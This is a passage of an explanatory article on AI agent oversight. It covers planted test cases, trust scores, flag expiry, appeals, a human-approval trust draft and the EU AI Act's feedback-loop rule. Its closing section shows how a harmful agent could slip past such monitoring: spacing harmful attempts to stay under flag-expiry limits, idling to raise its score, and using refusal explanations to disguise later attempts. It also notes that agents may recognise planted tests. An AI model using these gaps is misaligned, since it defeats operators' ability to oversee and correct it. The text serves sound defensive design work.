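Another way to get reliable answers is to plant cases whose correct outcome is already known. In the tiered design from AWS, software mixes made-up cases into a small share of an agent's traffic and checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones. AWS keeps the results out of production metrics, but its diagram shows them returning to the component that calculates trust, so a failed test may still affect the agent's standing.

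These cases test the agent, but harmless planted cases could also test the monitor. The ferry company could plant clearly authorised deletions for agents at each level of standing and count how many the monitor flags. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, 100 planted cases would produce about eight or nine flags, but at 0.4% they would probably produce none. This comparison takes far fewer checks than a random audit because the company doesn't have to wait for rare harm to occur.

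The planted cases must vary, since 100 versions of the same deletion would mostly test for one misunderstanding. They also need to run in an environment where the action has no real effect. A capable agent may recognise the tests, but this matters less when the company is testing the monitor rather than the agent.

### Verdicts and denials that depend on standing

Hiding an agent's record from the monitor keeps the agent's standing from affecting the next verdict. But the Bitcoin experiment showed that this can send more cases to people and doesn't work if the evidence itself reveals the score. An operator can first run the monitor on the same actions with and without the record. If the verdicts hardly differ, there is little to gain from hiding it.

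Another remedy is to keep the denial but not let it lower the agent's standing again. In the AgentCap example, the two denials caused by low trust would not have counted, so the agent's trust would have stayed at about 0.56 and it would have avoided the sandbox. The gate would only need to check whether an agent with the normal starting score would have been allowed to make the same request.

A similar rule works for a monitor that becomes stricter. The monitor judges each flagged action again at its ordinary setting, and the flag enters the record only if that setting also flags the action. Suppose the strict setting is Anthropic's first filter alone and the ordinary one is its full check. The rule would keep about 95% of the strict setting's false alarms out of the record. It would also leave out about 11% of the harmful actions that the strict setting caught, though the monitor would still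 block them.

The rule adds little computation because only flagged actions need a second verdict. The larger risk is that an agent could probe for weaknesses without losing standing, which is why AgentCap counts refusals. No experiment has yet tested how the rule affects real agents, so the argument for it depends on the arithmetic.

### Expiry and a way back

Expiry lowers the loop gain by limiting how long a flag counts. The evidence from credit records is mixed, though, and expiry alone cannot help an agent that keeps collecting new false alarms under a strict monitor. The operator therefore also needs to define how an agent can regain lost permissions through something it can still do. An agent that lost deployment rights could run trial deployments on a copy of the servers, judged at the ordinary level of strictness. It could also make a few real deployments under an engineer's supervision.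 Both provide evidence about how the agent would use the permission it lost. Trial deployments use computing time, while supervised ones take an engineer's attention and carry some risk of damage.

### Notice and appeal

Appeals can remove a mistaken flag from the record, but only if someone knows the flag exists and can read it. Evidence from credit reporting suggests how many errors remain until people check. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, about 1,000 consumers reviewed their credit reports with help. One in four found an error that could affect their credit score. One in five disputed an item and obtained a correction, and slightly more than one in ten saw their score change. Most of the changes were small, and only about one participant in 20 gained more than 25 points.

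A correction does not always prove that the original entry was wrong. American law generally gives credit bureaus 30 days to investigate a dispute, after which they must delete whatever they cannot verify. An agent operator could adopt the same rule and delete any disputed flag that no one confirms in time.

OpenAI's help page from June 2026 described a more limited process. Users whose requests went through extra checks could see a notice, and OpenAI said this did not by itself mean they had broken its rules. If the system kept blocking a clearly harmless request, users could contact support with the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. The page gave no deadline for a reply.

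The person who gave an agent its instruction is often best placed to appeal a flag. The ferry company's engineer, for example, could clear the branch deletion by producing the planning ticket. But the monitor in the opening example raised 5,795 flags per million actions, and spending five minutes on each would take 483 hours, so it makes sense to reserve appeals for flags that reduce an agent's permissions.

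A successful appeal should also cover the later flags that the mistake caused. At a loop gain of 0.8, one false alarm results in five flags on average, counting the first, so deleting only the first would leave four on the record. The operator can judge those four again at the ordinary level of strictness. The operator also has to restore any permissions that other agents lost through delegation.

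Appeal statistics are a poor measure of a monitor's accuracy because people dispute flags that inconvenience them, and nobody appeals when the monitor misses something harmful.

### A human decision between score and authority

Another option is to use a score to recommend changes to an agent's authority but have a person decide. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes such a system in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sato submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. This one-person proposal is not an agreed standard, and it expires in March 2027 unless Sato renews it.

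Each agent has five scores between 0 and 1, with a recommended starting value of 0.5:

- self-assessment: whether its stated confidence matches what the rules allow
- judgment: whether it asks people for help at the right moments
- effectiveness: whether it reaches its goals
- precision: whether it avoids having to undo its own actions
- adaptability: whether it changes its approach after a refusal

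Software can recommend a promotion only after at least 20 sessions, with every score above a set threshold, no score declining, and no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. A person must always approve the promotion. Reductions can be automatic only at the lowest of three levels of urgency.

This arrangement stops flags alone from causing the more serious reductions in authority. It is still awkward for an innocent agent, because mild evidence can lower the agent's authority without human review, but only a person can raise it again.

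When the rules require an agent to consult a person, the consultation doesn't affect the agent's judgment score. This prevents a loop, because an agent under closer supervision doesn't lose points merely for being supervised.

Other features could also create loops. For example, operators may require a minimum score for an action, such as a self-assessment score of 0.75 to read sensitive data. If an agent with a score of 0.74 confidently requests the data, the software refuses. A refusal after a confident request is a strongly negative signal for self-assessment, so the score falls further without anyone having to approve the change.

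Reducing an agent's authority can also cancel its existing credentials. If this ends a session, the cancellation counts as another strongly negative event, which triggers a recommendation for a further reduction. In this case a person has to approve that reduction, and can stop the cycle by recognising that the new evidence came from the earlier reduction.

Agents can also lose points for what people do. If an agent makes an urgent request for help and nobody responds in time, its judgment score falls sharply. If a person approves a request within 30 seconds, the default rule treats the question as trivial and slightly lowers the score. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them would therefore penalise the agent for asking.

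Sato illustrates the scheme with a made-up booking agent but reports no trial. The general argument for having a human decide depends on people noticing what software misses, but they often failed to do so when approving individual commands. Changes in authority are much rarer than commands, so reviewers could spend more time on each change.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

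*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the requirements of Article 15 apply only to high-risk systems. These include certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems that pose a significant risk to people in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The ferry company's coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants could.

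It is unclear whether the phrase "continue to learn" covers a system whose monitor runs on a fixed model while the standing scores around it change every day. The feedback loop is just as real in such a system. A broader part of the same paragraph could apply either way, because it requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

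Nolte and colleagues place accidental failures under the Act's robustness rules and deliberate attacks under its cybersecurity rules. An ordinary false alarm would then raise a robustness question, and a flag provoked by an outsider would raise a cybersecurity question. They also point out that the Act does not define "consistent" performance and leaves the detail to technical standards.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council set later dates for high-risk systems in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for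 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Where the remedies conflict

Letting flags expire can help a harmful agent as much as an innocent one. Suppose an operator deletes flags after 30 days and restricts any agent with three on its record. An agent that attempts something harmful every 16 days, and is flagged only for those attempts, will never have more than two flags. It could make 22 attempts in a year without losing any permissions. The operator could let unconfirmed flags expire but keep confirmed violations for much longer, though someone would have to review the flags to confirm them.

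Sato's draft has a similar problem, because a harmful agent could improve its score by doing nothing. Scores drift back towards the baseline during inactivity, so a score of 0.2 would rise to at least 0.35 after one half-life, which is between 30 and 60 days by default. This drift also contradicts another rule in the draft, that no score may rise without new evidence.

Human review can undo the benefit of hiding an agent's record. Under Sato's draft, every request for a human decision includes a summary of the agent's scores. The summary helps the reviewer judge how far to trust the agent, but it may also bias the verdict on the action. As a compromise, the reviewer could submit a verdict on the action before opening the summary.

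Explaining a refusal involves a similar trade-off, because the reasons can help an innocent agent meet a missing requirement but can also help a harmful one disguise its next attempt. An operator could send the full explanation to the agent's owner and give the agent only the steps that would make the action acceptable.

Random audits, appeals and promotion decisions also take time from the same reviewers. A company that adopts all three may tire its reviewers until they approve almost anything, and the audits would then miss harm as well. If reviewers are scarce, starting with changes that software can make alone is safer, such as not counting denials caused by an agent's low standing.
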